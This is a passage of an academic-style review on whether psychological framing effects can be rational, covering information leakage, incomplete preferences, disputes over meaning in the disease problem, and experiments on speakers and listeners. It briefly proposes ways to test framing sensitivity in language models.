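
Caamaño-Alegre argues that frames trigger default implicatures, which listeners add automatically when they hear a certain kind of phrase, without having to work out what a particular speaker intended. People who hear that some boys came usually conclude that not all of them did. Similarly, she thinks, people who read "75% lean" assume that beef is usually less lean. They may do so even in a survey whose author meant the two frames to be interchangeable.

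For Caamaño-Alegre, the important issue is whether it was rational to interpret the phrase by default, which comes before any question about the resulting choice. A default based on what is usual makes little sense in a situation without precedent, and she thinks that someone who applies it anyway is interpreting the description irrationally. She adds that analogies with familiar cases might sometimes make the default reasonable even then. On her account, a framing effect can therefore begin with a normal habit of interpretation and still be a mistake.

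### What a defence of a framing effect has to show

McKenzie and colleagues hold that a framing effect is rational only if the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a frame also justify how listeners respond to it, so leakage alone is not enough.

Leakage that fails this test is easy to find. Fisher discusses an example from the philosopher Stefano Predelli, who points out that people tend to say "belly button" to children, "navel" to adults and "umbilicus" to medical professionals. Someone who overhears the word can learn something about the audience. Suppose patients thought an operation near the "umbilicus" was safer than the same operation near the "navel". Their response would be unjustified, because the choice of word leaks information about the audience and not about the operation's safety.

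Sher and McKenzie describe an example from outside ordinary framing research. "If someone has trait X, they have trait Y" is logically equivalent to "if someone lacks Y, they lack X". People testing such a hypothesis tend to think the best evidence for it is the kind of case named in it, so they favour people with both traits under the first wording and people with neither under the second. This preference may be reasonable even though it looks inconsistent, because people also tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare things, and rare cases are often better evidence.

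For example, suppose the hypothesis is that dwarfism leads to extra fingers. A person of average height with ten fingers is weak evidence, because most people are like that whether or not the two conditions are related. A person with dwarfism and eleven fingers is much stronger evidence, because that combination would be very unusual if the conditions were unrelated. Rarity explains both why speakers mention the traits and why listeners should give more weight to the cases mentioned. If this is right, the wording should matter less to people who already know which traits are rare. Sher and McKenzie report that the effect almost disappeared when experimenters used familiar examples and reminded participants which events were rare.

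The double condition also limits how large a justified effect can be. Imagine a patient who would rate a treatment 6 out of 7 if it were better than usual and 4 if it were worse, and who initially thinks the two equally likely. If the doctor's words were as informative as those in the dice experiment, the probability that the treatment was better than usual would be about 70% after the positive frame and 21% after the negative one. The patient should then give average ratings of about 5.4 and 4.4:

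(70% × 6) + (30% × 4) = 5.4

(21% × 6) + (79% × 4) ≈ 4.4

A gap of one point would be reasonable, but three would be an overreaction, since even complete certainty would justify only two. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the general pattern of attribute framing effects, which is a claim about their direction. Showing that people respond by the right amount would require much more detailed evidence about how speakers choose their words.

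One objection is that experimenters usually assign frames at random. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the frames uninformative, because the circumstances no longer affect which one a participant sees. A participant who knew about the random assignment would have no reason to respond to the frame. But most participants aren't told, so they can reasonably read an experimenter's words as they would anyone else's. Whether their response is rational depends on what they have reason to believe about how the wording was chosen.

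This defence works less well for the people in McKenzie and colleagues' ground beef experiment who kept their different ratings after seeing both descriptions side by side. By then, they had seen that the experimenter was willing to use either description, so the choice between them was no longer much of a clue. They may have been imagining two labels in a shop, each chosen by a seller for a reason. Otherwise, it is hard to see how leakage could justify the different ratings.

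A response can also meet the double condition by luck. Someone might prefer "75% lean" only because "lean" sounds pleasant, and happen to give the same rating that a sensible inference would support. To show that people are reasoning well, and not only that their ratings are defensible, researchers need evidence that the ratings change when the information behind the inference changes.

Risky-choice framing is the hardest case for the account. In the disease problem, the gain wording applies to both programs, so even if a speaker who says "saved" is leaking a favourable attitude, it is unclear why the listener should take it as a recommendation for the sure option in particular. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people who preferred the sure option were more likely to describe it by the number of lives saved, which is some evidence of leakage. But participants tended to describe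 the gamble by both the lives it might save and the deaths it might cause, whichever option they preferred. Each version of the standard problem uses only one of these descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show what a listener should infer from the standard wording. Sher and McKenzie wrote in 2008 that "we do not know" whether leakage is important in such problems. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues still knew of no study establishing that risky-choice framing meets both parts of the condition.

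## The case that more than one choice is permissible

Information leakage does not yet explain why people choose differently in the disease problem. Even if the wording tells a person nothing, the charge of incoherence assumes that one of the two programs is better for that person. But Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that a person's values may leave the two programs unranked, so that choosing either one is no mistake.

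### Indifference and having no ranking

A person may have no preference between two options because they are exactly indifferent or because their values don't rank the two. A slight improvement to one option always ends indifference, but it may not settle a choice that the person's values leave open. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. This person has no preference between the hat and $15, and an extra cent doesn't change that, even though $15.01 is clearly better than $15.

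If rational preferences had to be complete, every rational person would need an exact price for everything. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that people have such prices and no clear argument that they should. In their view, a theory of rational choice can't determine what people should value or how precisely they should value it.

Gaps also appear when people care about two things but haven't settled exactly how much each matters. In McKenzie and colleagues' example, every option has two scores, and the first counts between two and three times as much as the second. If the scores are for a flat's location and size, the flat's value is *w* × location + size, where *w*, the weight on location, can be anything from 2 to 3.

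| Flat (location, size) | Value if *w* = 2 | Value if *w* = 2.5 | Value if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| (4, 7.6) | 15.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

The (5, 5) flat beats the (4, 6) flat at every weight, so the buyer's values rank that pair. It loses to the (4, 7.5) flat if *w* is 2 and beats it if *w* is 3. The buyer's values don't favour one weight over another, so they don't rank these two flats. Raising the (4, 7.5) flat's size score to 7.6 improves it, but it still loses to (5, 5) if *w* is 3. The buyer has no ranking as long as that flat's size score is between 7 and 8.

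Now suppose two brochures give the same facts, but one is worded to emphasize location and the other size. The buyer chooses (5, 5) after reading the first and would have chosen (4, 7.5) after reading the second. Neither choice is worse by the buyer's own values, so the difference isn't evidence of a mistake. Choosing (4, 6) over (5, 5) would be a mistake however the brochure was worded. Sher and McKenzie conclude that framing effects of this kind are neither good nor bad in a single choice, provided the person never picks an option that is definitely worse. A series of choices raises further problems, including whether someone could exploit the gaps.

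The defence doesn't cover everyone who finds a choice difficult. Someone who wants the cheaper of two complicated mortgages may be unable to work out which that is, but there is a right answer. If the wording determines the choice, the person will pick the more expensive mortgage under one of the frames. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this kind of ignorance from a real gap in a person's values, and acknowledge that it raises its own difficult questions.

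Incompleteness also doesn't explain the direction of a framing effect. If the students' values in the original disease problem permitted either program, something must still have led so many of them to choose the same way. It could have been the psychological tendencies that Tversky and Kahneman described in prospect theory. One can accept their explanation of the choices and still reject their conclusion that the choices are irrational.

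However, a defender of incomplete preferences could excuse almost any inconsistency by saying that the person had no ranking of the options. This defence is convincing only with independent evidence that the ranking is missing, such as choices that stay unsettled when one option improves slightly.

### When values conflict

Sher and McKenzie distinguish imprecise values from conflicting ones. Their example of conflict is a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre. The student was torn between his duty as a citizen to leave the country and fight the Nazis, and his duty as a son to stay at home and support his mother. If he had no principle for deciding between these duties, he may have had no overall ranking of the two options.

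The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez uses conflicts like this to defend framing effects in a 2020 book and a 2022 article. He argues that different frames bring out different reasons, and that a rational person facing a hard choice should be able to look at it through more than one frame. The person may then value an act differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same act.

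One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail to Troy. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and thinks they can be rational.

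One of the 27 commentaries the journal published on the article, Lau's *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, objects that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without being inconsistent. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer, all else being equal, to fail his people rather than murder his daughter, and still conclude that he should make the sacrifice in this case. Once he has taken everything into account, what he calls the act makes no difference.

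Lau makes a similar objection to Bermúdez's account of self-control. Bermúdez suggests that people can hold out for a larger, later reward by thinking of it as "having successfully resisted" the smaller reward available now. Lau replies that if resisting temptation is valuable, the later reward had that value all along. The new description helps people correct an earlier underestimate, so it doesn't show that the reward's value depends on how they describe it.

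*Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022) also denies that quasi-cyclical preferences best represent Agamemnon. It offers two alternatives, one for readers who think of preferences as a ranking of what is better for the agent and one for those who think of them as dispositions to act.

Lau's objection works well if Agamemnon can weigh his duties against each other. Sartre's student may not have been able to, which is why his case seems so hard. If he wasn't, it is simpler to say that he had no ranking than that his preferences almost went in a circle. Sher and McKenzie, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, recommend something like this because they think Bermúdez's conclusions would be more secure as part of a general case against completeness.

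They also point out that "frame" can mean either the words a person reads or the person's way of thinking about a problem. Description invariance is only about the words. Nobody changed the wording of Agamemnon's choice, so his case is relevant to framing experiments only if wording can lead people to adopt one way of thinking rather than another.

Most experiments show each participant only one frame, so a participant who goes along with it hasn't done what Bermúdez considers rational, which is to look at the problem from several sides. McKenzie and colleagues write that much more work would be needed to show that any particular framing effect reflects this kind of flexibility, and that Bermúdez doesn't explain simple risky-choice effects in this way. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez is too cautious and that rational framing effects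 may extend to many of the classic experiments. The disease problem leaves room for this view because, as McKenzie and colleagues told their participants, one person might reasonably aim to guarantee that some people survive, and another to create a chance that everyone will.

### Whether the options mean the same thing

*Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (Mandel, 2022) argues that Bermúdez pays too little attention to the more basic question of whether the two frames describe the same options. If they don't, experiments that compare them can't show that people are irrational, and a theory of rational framing has nothing to defend.

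The two versions of the standard problem may not give people the same information, because each describes the gamble in full but only part of the sure option. When Anton Kühberger gave participants a full description in 1995, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the framing effect disappeared. He still defends this explanation in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, arguing that people often focus on what a problem states explicitly and ignore the rest.

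The newest evidence supports only part of this explanation. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 18 combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions on 1,697 American adults. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard descriptions, participants took the gamble in 24% of choices under gain wording and 48% under loss wording. When both options were described completely, the figures were 25% and 35%. Completing the descriptions therefore removed more than half of the gap, but a clear difference remained. Earlier studies may have missed this remaining difference because they typically had fewer than 100 people read the complete descriptions, compared with 477 in DeKay's experiment.

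DeKay thinks the remaining effect comes from how people respond to negatives. In the gain version, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", which makes the sure option more attractive. In the loss version, "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die", which makes the gamble more attractive. In the model that best fitted his data, "400 people will not be saved" scored only −0.23 on a scale where "no people will be saved" scored −1. He estimated this number from the same choices the model was meant to explain, but the model also fitted data from an earlier experiment well.

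Mandel attributes the framing effect to people reading "200 people" as "at least 200 people". In a 2014 experiment, he tried to block this reading by adding "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell by half, but with only about 38 people in each group, the drop was not statistically significant. In another of his experiments, the usual framing effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact. This fits his explanation, although people who read numbers differently may also differ in other ways.

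Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the "exactly" test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the experiment with "exactly" in his classes every year. Across two years and 250 students, 63% chose the sure option in the gain version and 25% in the loss version, a gap about as large as in experiments without the word.

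Some people probably do read the sure option as a minimum ("at least 200 people will be saved"), but this can't be the whole explanation. McKenzie and colleagues also object that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money. DeKay's complete descriptions are further evidence against it, because if 200 of 600 people will be saved and 400 will not, the number saved can't be more than 200.

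In *Goodness*, Geurts explains why two descriptions of the same facts can seem to conflict when they follow "It's good that". He imagines a plane crash in which 200 of the 600 people on board survive. He argues that people who hear "good" assume that more of the thing mentioned would be better. "It's good that 200 people survived" therefore suggests that more survivors would have been better, while "It's good that 400 people died" suggests that more deaths would have been better.

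Geurts thinks this assumption is a default that listeners can drop, not part of the meaning of "good". It is based on their experience that more of a good thing is usually better. The assumption also explains why "It's good that 200 people survived" is compatible with "It's bad that 400 people died". The first sentence compares the outcome with fewer survivors, and the second compares it with fewer deaths.

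In *Framing, scales, and human rationality*, Geurts argues that framing experiments show rationality rather than irrationality. His examples show that a person can, without contradiction, call an outcome good under one description and bad under the other. But choosing between two programs requires comparing them with each other. The sure option may look good compared with saving nobody and bad compared with losing nobody, but it is the same option, and Geurts treats the two descriptions of the crash as equivalent. His account may therefore be better at explaining why people's evaluations shift than at justifying a reversal in their choices.

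### Errors in the laboratory and mistakes outside it

Even if a framing effect breaks a valid rule in an experiment, people may not do badly in ordinary life. In 1987 the psychologist David Funder distinguished errors, which break a rule of good judgment in an artificial experimental task, from mistakes, which happen in natural conditions and have real consequences.

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a drawing of two tables by the psychologist Roger Shepard. The two tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower because it seems to extend away from the viewer. The visual system corrects for distance, as it should with real tables. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who respond to framing fail to correct for wording the way vision corrects for angle and light. In Shepard's drawing, a similar visual correction causes the error. McKenzie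 and colleagues add that a patient who lost his sight at age three and regained it 40 years later did not see the illusion. He avoided the error because he had trouble seeing depth in pictures.

People who use Funder's distinction usually concede that a response is an error but deny that it is a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues think that most framing effects are neither. They don't count these effects as errors because description invariance assumes complete preferences and uninformative wording. They don't see them as evidence of mistakes because people's values are imprecise in everyday life too, and speakers there choose their words for reasons, so a listener who ignored the wording could be making a mistake.

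McKenzie and colleagues make an exception for certain combinations of choices. In a study Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984, many people took a sure gain in one problem and gambled to avoid a loss in the next. The amounts were chosen so that this pair of choices was slightly worse than the opposite pair, whatever the person's values. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error, but doubt that such carefully arranged problems are common outside the laboratory.

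Their argument still allows that a single choice can be a serious mistake. In the lung cancer experiment, more people chose radiation when the statistics described deaths instead of survivors, although more surgery patients were alive after five years. A patient who cared only about being alive in five years, and who already had all the statistics, would be mistaken to choose radiation because of the wording. McKenzie and colleagues would agree, since they think researchers who know what a person wants should ask directly whether the choice serves it. But they reject inferring that a choice is bad from inconsistency alone.

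### How the explanations differ in a language model

A language model could respond to framing for any of these reasons, or for several at once, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

| Explanation | What the frame does | What would count as evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | Changes the model's beliefs about the circumstances | Its estimate of the usual survival rate changes with the frame, and the framing effect shrinks when the prompt states that rate |
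| Incomplete preferences | Settles a choice that the model's values leave open | Its choices are unsettled under neutral wording and stay that way when one option improves slightly |
| Difference in meaning | Changes what the model takes the options to be | It interprets "200" as "at least 200", and the framing effect disappears when the descriptions are exact and complete |

Incomplete preferences are the hardest to test for. If a framing effect persists after one option is slightly improved, the model isn't exactly indifferent, but the effect could come from either incomplete preferences or a strong bias. Neutral wording can help distinguish the two. If a model firmly prefers one option under neutral wording, and still prefers it when the other improves a little, a frame that reverses its choice probably isn't settling a choice its preferences leave open. Mixed answers to a neutral prompt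 are only weak evidence of incomplete preferences, since models can vary their answers at random.

It is also unclear whether a model has values of its own that its choices could serve. Researchers can avoid this question by asking the model to advise someone else. A prompt could say that a client cares two to three times as much about a flat's location as about its size, and then describe two flats, scored for location and size, in wording that emphasises one or the other. Recommending (4, 6) over (5, 5) would be a mistake under any wording. If the choice were between (4, 7.5) and (5, 5), the model could recommend either flat, or say that the client's priorities don't settle the matter. If (4, 7.5) were replaced by (4, 9), which is better than (5, 5) at every weight the client accepts, the model should recommend (4, 9) under any wording. A model whose recommendation changed with the wording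 would be giving the client bad advice under one of the frames.

To test for differences in meaning, researchers could give a model DeKay's 18 combinations of descriptions and separately ask it to estimate how many people each program would save. If its estimates are the same under both frames but its choices still differ when both options are fully described, the model interprets the options as equivalent, and something other than a difference in meaning must explain its choices.

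## How people choose and interpret frames

The information leakage account depends on three claims about ordinary speech: speakers choose frames for reasons that bear on the listener's decision, listeners infer those reasons, and this inference, not just the sound of the words, changes the listener's judgment. Psychologists have tested all three claims on people, and researchers can compare language models against the results.

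### Why speakers choose one frame over another

In the dice experiment, speakers tended to mention the colour that came up more often than expected. Sher and McKenzie also wanted to know whether a speaker's opinion affects the choice of frame. They started from a 1989 finding by Duchon and colleagues. Participants playing supervisors gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed.

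Sher and McKenzie also had participants describe a team instead of judging one. Half read about leading researchers who took on very difficult projects, and whose failures were valiant and whose successes were revolutionary. The other half read about an utterly incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants then reported on the team to an imaginary supervisor by circling words and filling in blanks. In one sentence, they had to choose between giving the team's success rate and giving its failure rate. Those who had read about the strong team were much more likely to give the success rate.

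The better researchers also attempted harder projects, so neither team had an obvious "usual" success rate to beat. Participants therefore seem to have chosen a frame based on what they thought of the team. But real speakers rarely have to describe teams this brilliant or this hopeless. The experiment shows that a listener can learn a speaker's opinion from a frame, but it doesn't measure how much listeners can learn from a typical one.

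Speakers don't have to know why they choose a frame. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated one of McKenzie and Nelson's 2003 experiments in Japanese. Participants read that a glass had been empty or full and was now at the halfway mark, then chose the more natural description. When the glass had been empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had been full. Of those who followed the expected pattern, 47% gave the earlier level as their reason.

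In a second experiment, participants estimated how much water was in a pictured glass that was nearly empty or nearly full, and then described a picture of a half-full glass. Of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% of those who had first seen the nearly full one. Nobody who followed this pattern mentioned the first picture as a reason. This supports the leakage account in one way, because the account doesn't require speakers to intend a hint. But the speakers' words partly reflected the first glass, and a listener wants to know about the glass being described.

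The choice of frame also depends on the question the speaker is answering. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, gave participants 16 scenarios, such as an animal shelter where the share of dogs had fallen to 65% and the share of cats had risen to 35%. When asked to describe the latest year, participants tended to mention the larger group, and which group had grown made no consistent difference. When asked to describe the change over time, they mostly mentioned the group that had grown.

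A listener who doesn't know which question the speaker had in mind may draw the wrong conclusion. Doctors may say "85% survive" simply because most patients do, in which case the phrase is only weak evidence that a treatment is better than usual. Saying "15% die" would go against that habit, so it should be stronger evidence that the treatment is worse than usual.

### What listeners conclude

McKenzie and Nelson also tested listeners, who read descriptions of cups of water and medical treatments. According to Sher and McKenzie, the listeners correctly inferred the speaker's reference point from the frame. People's actions showed the same sensitivity in the water-pouring experiment, where those asked for a half-empty cup tended to choose the one that had started out full. The result was the same for other amounts, such as "1/4-full" versus "3/4-empty".

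Pander Maat and colleagues report that in a Dutch replication, 84% of participants who had to hand over a half-empty cup chose the one they had poured water out of, while only 60% of those who had to hand over a half-full cup chose the one they had poured water into. This fits Fisher's argument that "half empty" should be the stronger signal, but a general preference for the cup they had poured from would also explain it. If people would choose that cup 62% of the time without hearing either phrase, then each phrase shifted their choices by 22 points.

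Speakers' habits are better evidence on this point. In McKenzie and Nelson's experiment, 59.5% of participants called a glass at the halfway mark "half full", counting both those who read that it had been empty and those who read that it had been full. "Half empty" was therefore the less common phrase, and an English listener should learn slightly more from it. Honda and colleagues found the reverse in Japanese, where most participants preferred "half empty" even when the glass had started out empty. Consider a listener who knows these habits and initially thinks that the glass was equally likely to have been empty or full:

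P(it had been empty | "half full") = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.21) ≈ 66%

P(it had been full | "half empty") = 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.60) ≈ 57%

For this listener, "half full" is the stronger signal because Japanese speakers used it less often. So the extra force of "half empty" in English comes from how English speakers talk, not from anything special about emptiness.

People draw much weaker inferences about things other than glasses. In a written test that Pander Maat and colleagues describe, participants read 16 statements that each gave a proportion for a particular year, such as the proportion of healthy or unhealthy fats in Dutch supermarket products. They then said whether the proportion had been lower or higher in an earlier year. Of their answers, 58% implied that the proportion mentioned had risen, compared with the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. Pander Maat and colleagues suggest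 that glasses may be a special case because "full" and "empty" are so closely tied to filling and emptying.

### From inferences to judgments

Someone could draw the right inference from a frame without using it. A patient who hears "15% die" might conclude that the usual death rate is lower, and yet dislike the treatment only because death is unpleasant to think about. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, includes an experiment that separates the inference from the words. Leong first published it in 2017 with McKenzie, Sher and Johannes Müller-Trede. It had three steps:

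1. People in one group, the "modelers", read about something in either a positive or a negative frame and estimated the usual level.
2. The experimenters passed these estimates to people in a second group, the "recipients", who read a full description that gave both sides of the proportion.
3. The recipients rated the thing described.

Psychologists call this a yoked design, because what each recipient learns depends on what a particular modeler answered. Suppose one modeler reads "85% survive" and guesses that 80% of patients usually survive, while another reads "15% die" and guesses 90%. Both recipients read that 85% of patients survive and 15% die, but the one who learns of the 80% guess has reason to think the treatment better than usual, and the one who learns of the 90% guess has reason to think it worse.

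The recipients reproduced the framing effect even though none of them saw a frame. Those whose estimates came from modelers in the positive condition gave higher ratings than those whose estimates came from modelers in the negative condition, so the inferences alone are enough to produce the effect.

They may not be the only cause. The modelers had to state an estimate, which ordinary listeners might never form unless asked, and the recipients couldn't overlook a number that the experimenters gave them. Pleasant and unpleasant associations could still add to the effect when people read the frames themselves.

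Leong also reports the basketball study that Fisher discusses. Participants who knew more about basketball, and so had less need to infer anything from the wording, were less affected by how a player's record was framed. They were no less affected than other participants by the framing of a medical treatment, so they weren't simply more careful readers.

The basketball result doesn't rule out the association theory, because experts may hold firmer opinions, so that an unpleasant word, like any other influence, moves them less. But firmer opinions wouldn't explain the responses of the recipients in the yoked experiment, who all read the same words.

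### Whether it matters who chose the words

If people treat wording as a hint, they should care whether the speaker was free to choose it and had any reason to be helpful. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested whether they do in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. Some conditions limited the speaker's freedom to choose a frame, and others made the speaker the listener's competitor instead of a collaborator.

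Competition consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only occasionally, mainly in experiments where the same people took part in more than one condition. The contrast between conditions may have drawn their attention to the limit.

The second result is awkward for the leakage account. A speaker who has to say "90% chance of winning" reveals nothing through the choice of frame, like a shop that labels all its beef by the percentage of lean meat, so a listener who understands the constraint should ignore the frame completely. Competition between speaker and listener is a less decisive test, because people who distrust a rival might discount everything the rival says. The account's clearest prediction is therefore about speakers who have no choice of frame, but the evidence for the account is weakest in that case.

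In an experiment by Leong and McKenzie, 439 students imagined that they were recruiting for a basketball team and read that a player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some learned that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrase, and others that a computer had picked it at random. Both groups valued the player more highly when they read "made", and the difference was not significantly smaller when the computer had picked the phrase.

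In two further experiments, participants imagined a friend describing ground beef that had a torn label. In some versions, the tear had removed "15% fat" and the friend said "85% lean", the only description left. In others, the friend went out of their way to use the missing description. Neither change detectably affected how strongly participants responded to the frame, so the experiments provide no evidence that people adjust for how a speaker came to use the words. However, with about 100 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

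Sher and McKenzie had raised this possibility in 2006, in a passage that Leong quotes. People may draw conclusions from frames so quickly and unconsciously that knowing about the speaker's situation makes no difference. Similarly, Sue may look happy to Bob even if he knows that a nervous disorder makes the corners of her mouth curl upwards.

This would explain the results, but it weakens the claim that people are reasoning well. If Bob knows about the disorder and still treats Sue as happy because she smiles, he is making an error. A recruiter who knows that a computer picked "missed 60%" and marks the player down anyway makes the same kind of error. The habit may serve people well in conversation, where speakers usually do choose their words, but on this account it looks more like a visual illusion than like reasoning about a speaker. Kahneman and Tversky made that comparison in 1984. A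 plain dislike of the word "missed" would also produce the same ratings.

People adapted much better when they played a game with a real partner. Leong divided 146 students into pairs. In each round, the speaker saw how full two cups were and sent the listener a message that described the first cup by either its fullness or its emptiness. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether the first cup was fuller or emptier than the second. For 16 rounds, both players earned a point if the guess was right. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only if the guess was wrong.

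| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the first cup was fuller | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when the first cup was emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Listener guessed correctly | 78% | 54% |

When speakers and listeners had opposing interests, speakers stopped choosing the frame according to which cup was fuller, and listeners stopped responding to it. The listeners may not have thought about the speaker's motives. They found out after every round whether they had been right, so they could have learned from experience that the messages were useless.

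Some listeners may also have just matched "full" with "fuller". Leong tested another 49 pairs with shared interests, but asked the listeners whether the *second* cup was fuller or emptier than the first. These pairs were as likely to use the code that the leakage account predicts as the opposite code, in which "full" meant that the first cup was emptier. Averaged over both ways of asking, pairs still favored the predicted code, following it in 53% of rounds and the opposite code in 26%.

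Leong describes a similar game about default options, run by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald. Players accepted an option another player had preselected for them 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned, but only 58% of the time when they weren't. People seem to readily consider whether a speaker shares their interests, but they are much worse at considering whether the speaker could have said anything else.

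### Whether people who are better at taking hints show larger effects

Comparing people is another way to test the account. If framing effects come from inference, people who are good at working out what a speaker thinks should show larger effects. If the effects come from lapses of attention or care, one might expect these people to show smaller effects.

Holmes and colleagues tested this with 1,593 participants and sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math". Reversing the order of the groups gives a logically equivalent sentence, but the original presents boys as the standard for girls to meet. In the first experiment, participants read a short article on research that had found no difference between girls' and boys' performance in maths. Half of them read the comparisons in one order, and the rest read them in the other. They then had to say which group was naturally more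 skilled.

Participants also took a test about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans. In some questions, they read that a journalist thought one group was better at something, such as running, and guessed how he would word a sentence saying the two groups were equal. In others, they read such a sentence and guessed what the journalist believed.

Participants who favoured the group that the maths article treated as the standard answered 80% of the test questions as expected, compared with 70% for other participants. In two further experiments, which compared children from different Canadian provinces or American states, the figures were 83% and 75%. The test predicted people's judgments better than measures of reflective thinking or the ability to read emotions from people's eyes.

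These gaps are modest, and the test resembles the task it is supposed to predict. But half of its questions asked people to choose words based on a belief, rather than infer a belief from words, and Holmes and colleagues found that this half predicted the framing effect separately.

People who notice a hint don't have to accept it. Participants in the first experiment also said which part of the article had influenced them most, and 71% pointed to the sentences that compared girls with boys. The framing effect was smaller among these people:

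| Share who said that boys are naturally more skilled | Boys as the standard | Girls as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to the comparison | 51% | 29% |
| Did not | 77% | 35% |

Those who pointed to the comparison did about as well as the others on the inference test, so they probably understood the hint and resisted it. The difference between the two groups was not significant when the article compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom there was no stereotype to resist. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect because it relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

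Holmes and colleagues call the framing effect a sensible response to the syntax. This is easier to accept for what readers conclude about the writer than for what they conclude about children. A writer who treats boys as the standard may well believe that boys are better at maths. But the article said that researchers had analysed about seven million students' scores and found that the two groups performed equally well, and one writer's prejudice is poor evidence against that. The effect would be rational in McKenzie and colleagues' sense only if whatever led the writer to choose the sentence also justified the reader's belief about children. Participants also had to pick one group or the other, so even a faint hint could determine their answer.

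Skill at inference doesn't predict every framing effect. In *Exploring the Role of Pragmatic Reasoning in Linguistic Framing Effects*, Krishnamurthy, Elpers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar test and compared people's scores with their responses to several kinds of framing. The scores predicted how much identity labels changed people's attitudes towards illegal immigration, but not the size of the other effects. Two of those other effects depended instead on whether participants recognised that the wording had influenced them.

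Krishnamurthy and colleagues suspect that inference also played a role in the other cases and that their test failed to detect it. They may be right, but the results would look the same if some framing effects had nothing to do with inference. To defend the broader claim, researchers need a test that also predicts those effects.

### Why the disease problem remains unexplained

Most of these experiments involve describing one thing, or two groups that are supposed to be equal. In the disease problem, people choose between two programs with different risks, and it is much harder to say what they could learn from the wording.

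Sher and McKenzie ran a preliminary experiment on how speakers choose frames. Participants read complete descriptions of both programs, which stated, for example, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. They said which program they preferred and how strongly. They then circled "be saved" or "die" and filled in the numbers to describe the programs to a committee that would choose between them.

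Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it by the number of people it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. People who preferred the sure option strongly were more likely to do this than people who preferred it weakly. A committee member who knew these habits, and who initially thought that the speaker was equally likely to prefer either program, could draw the following conclusions from the description of the sure option:

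P(speaker prefers the sure option | "saved") = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63%

P(speaker prefers the sure option | "die") = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52) ≈ 27%

If the committee member trusted the speaker's judgment, the wording would be a reason to lean towards the sure option after "saved" and towards the gamble after "die", as Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

But these speakers worded each program separately and usually mentioned both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble. Listeners therefore can't rely on the 81% and 48% figures when they hear the standard wording, which uses one frame for both programs. Sher and McKenzie point out that what a speaker reveals with a shared frame need not be the sum of what separate frames would reveal.

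The direction of the effect is also hard to explain by leakage. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people may hear "90% chance of winning" as a recommendation to take the risk. By the same reasoning, describing the gamble in terms of lives saved should make it more attractive, yet people take the gamble less often under that wording. A leakage explanation would need to include a reason why favourable wording makes the sure option more appealing by a larger amount than it does the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, nobody has given one.

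In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants did have to choose one frame for both programs. They had to persuade a listener to pick a particular program, and they were more likely to use the "saved" wording when arguing for the sure option. Sher and McKenzie worried that these participants had imagined how a listener would react to each version, which people might not do in ordinary conversation.

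The argument also risks being circular. If speakers choose "saved" because they know it makes listeners cautious, something else must have made listeners cautious in the first place. Once the habit existed, though, it could sustain itself, because listeners would be right to take the wording as a sign of what the speaker wants.

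## Whether a language model can treat a prompt's wording as a signal

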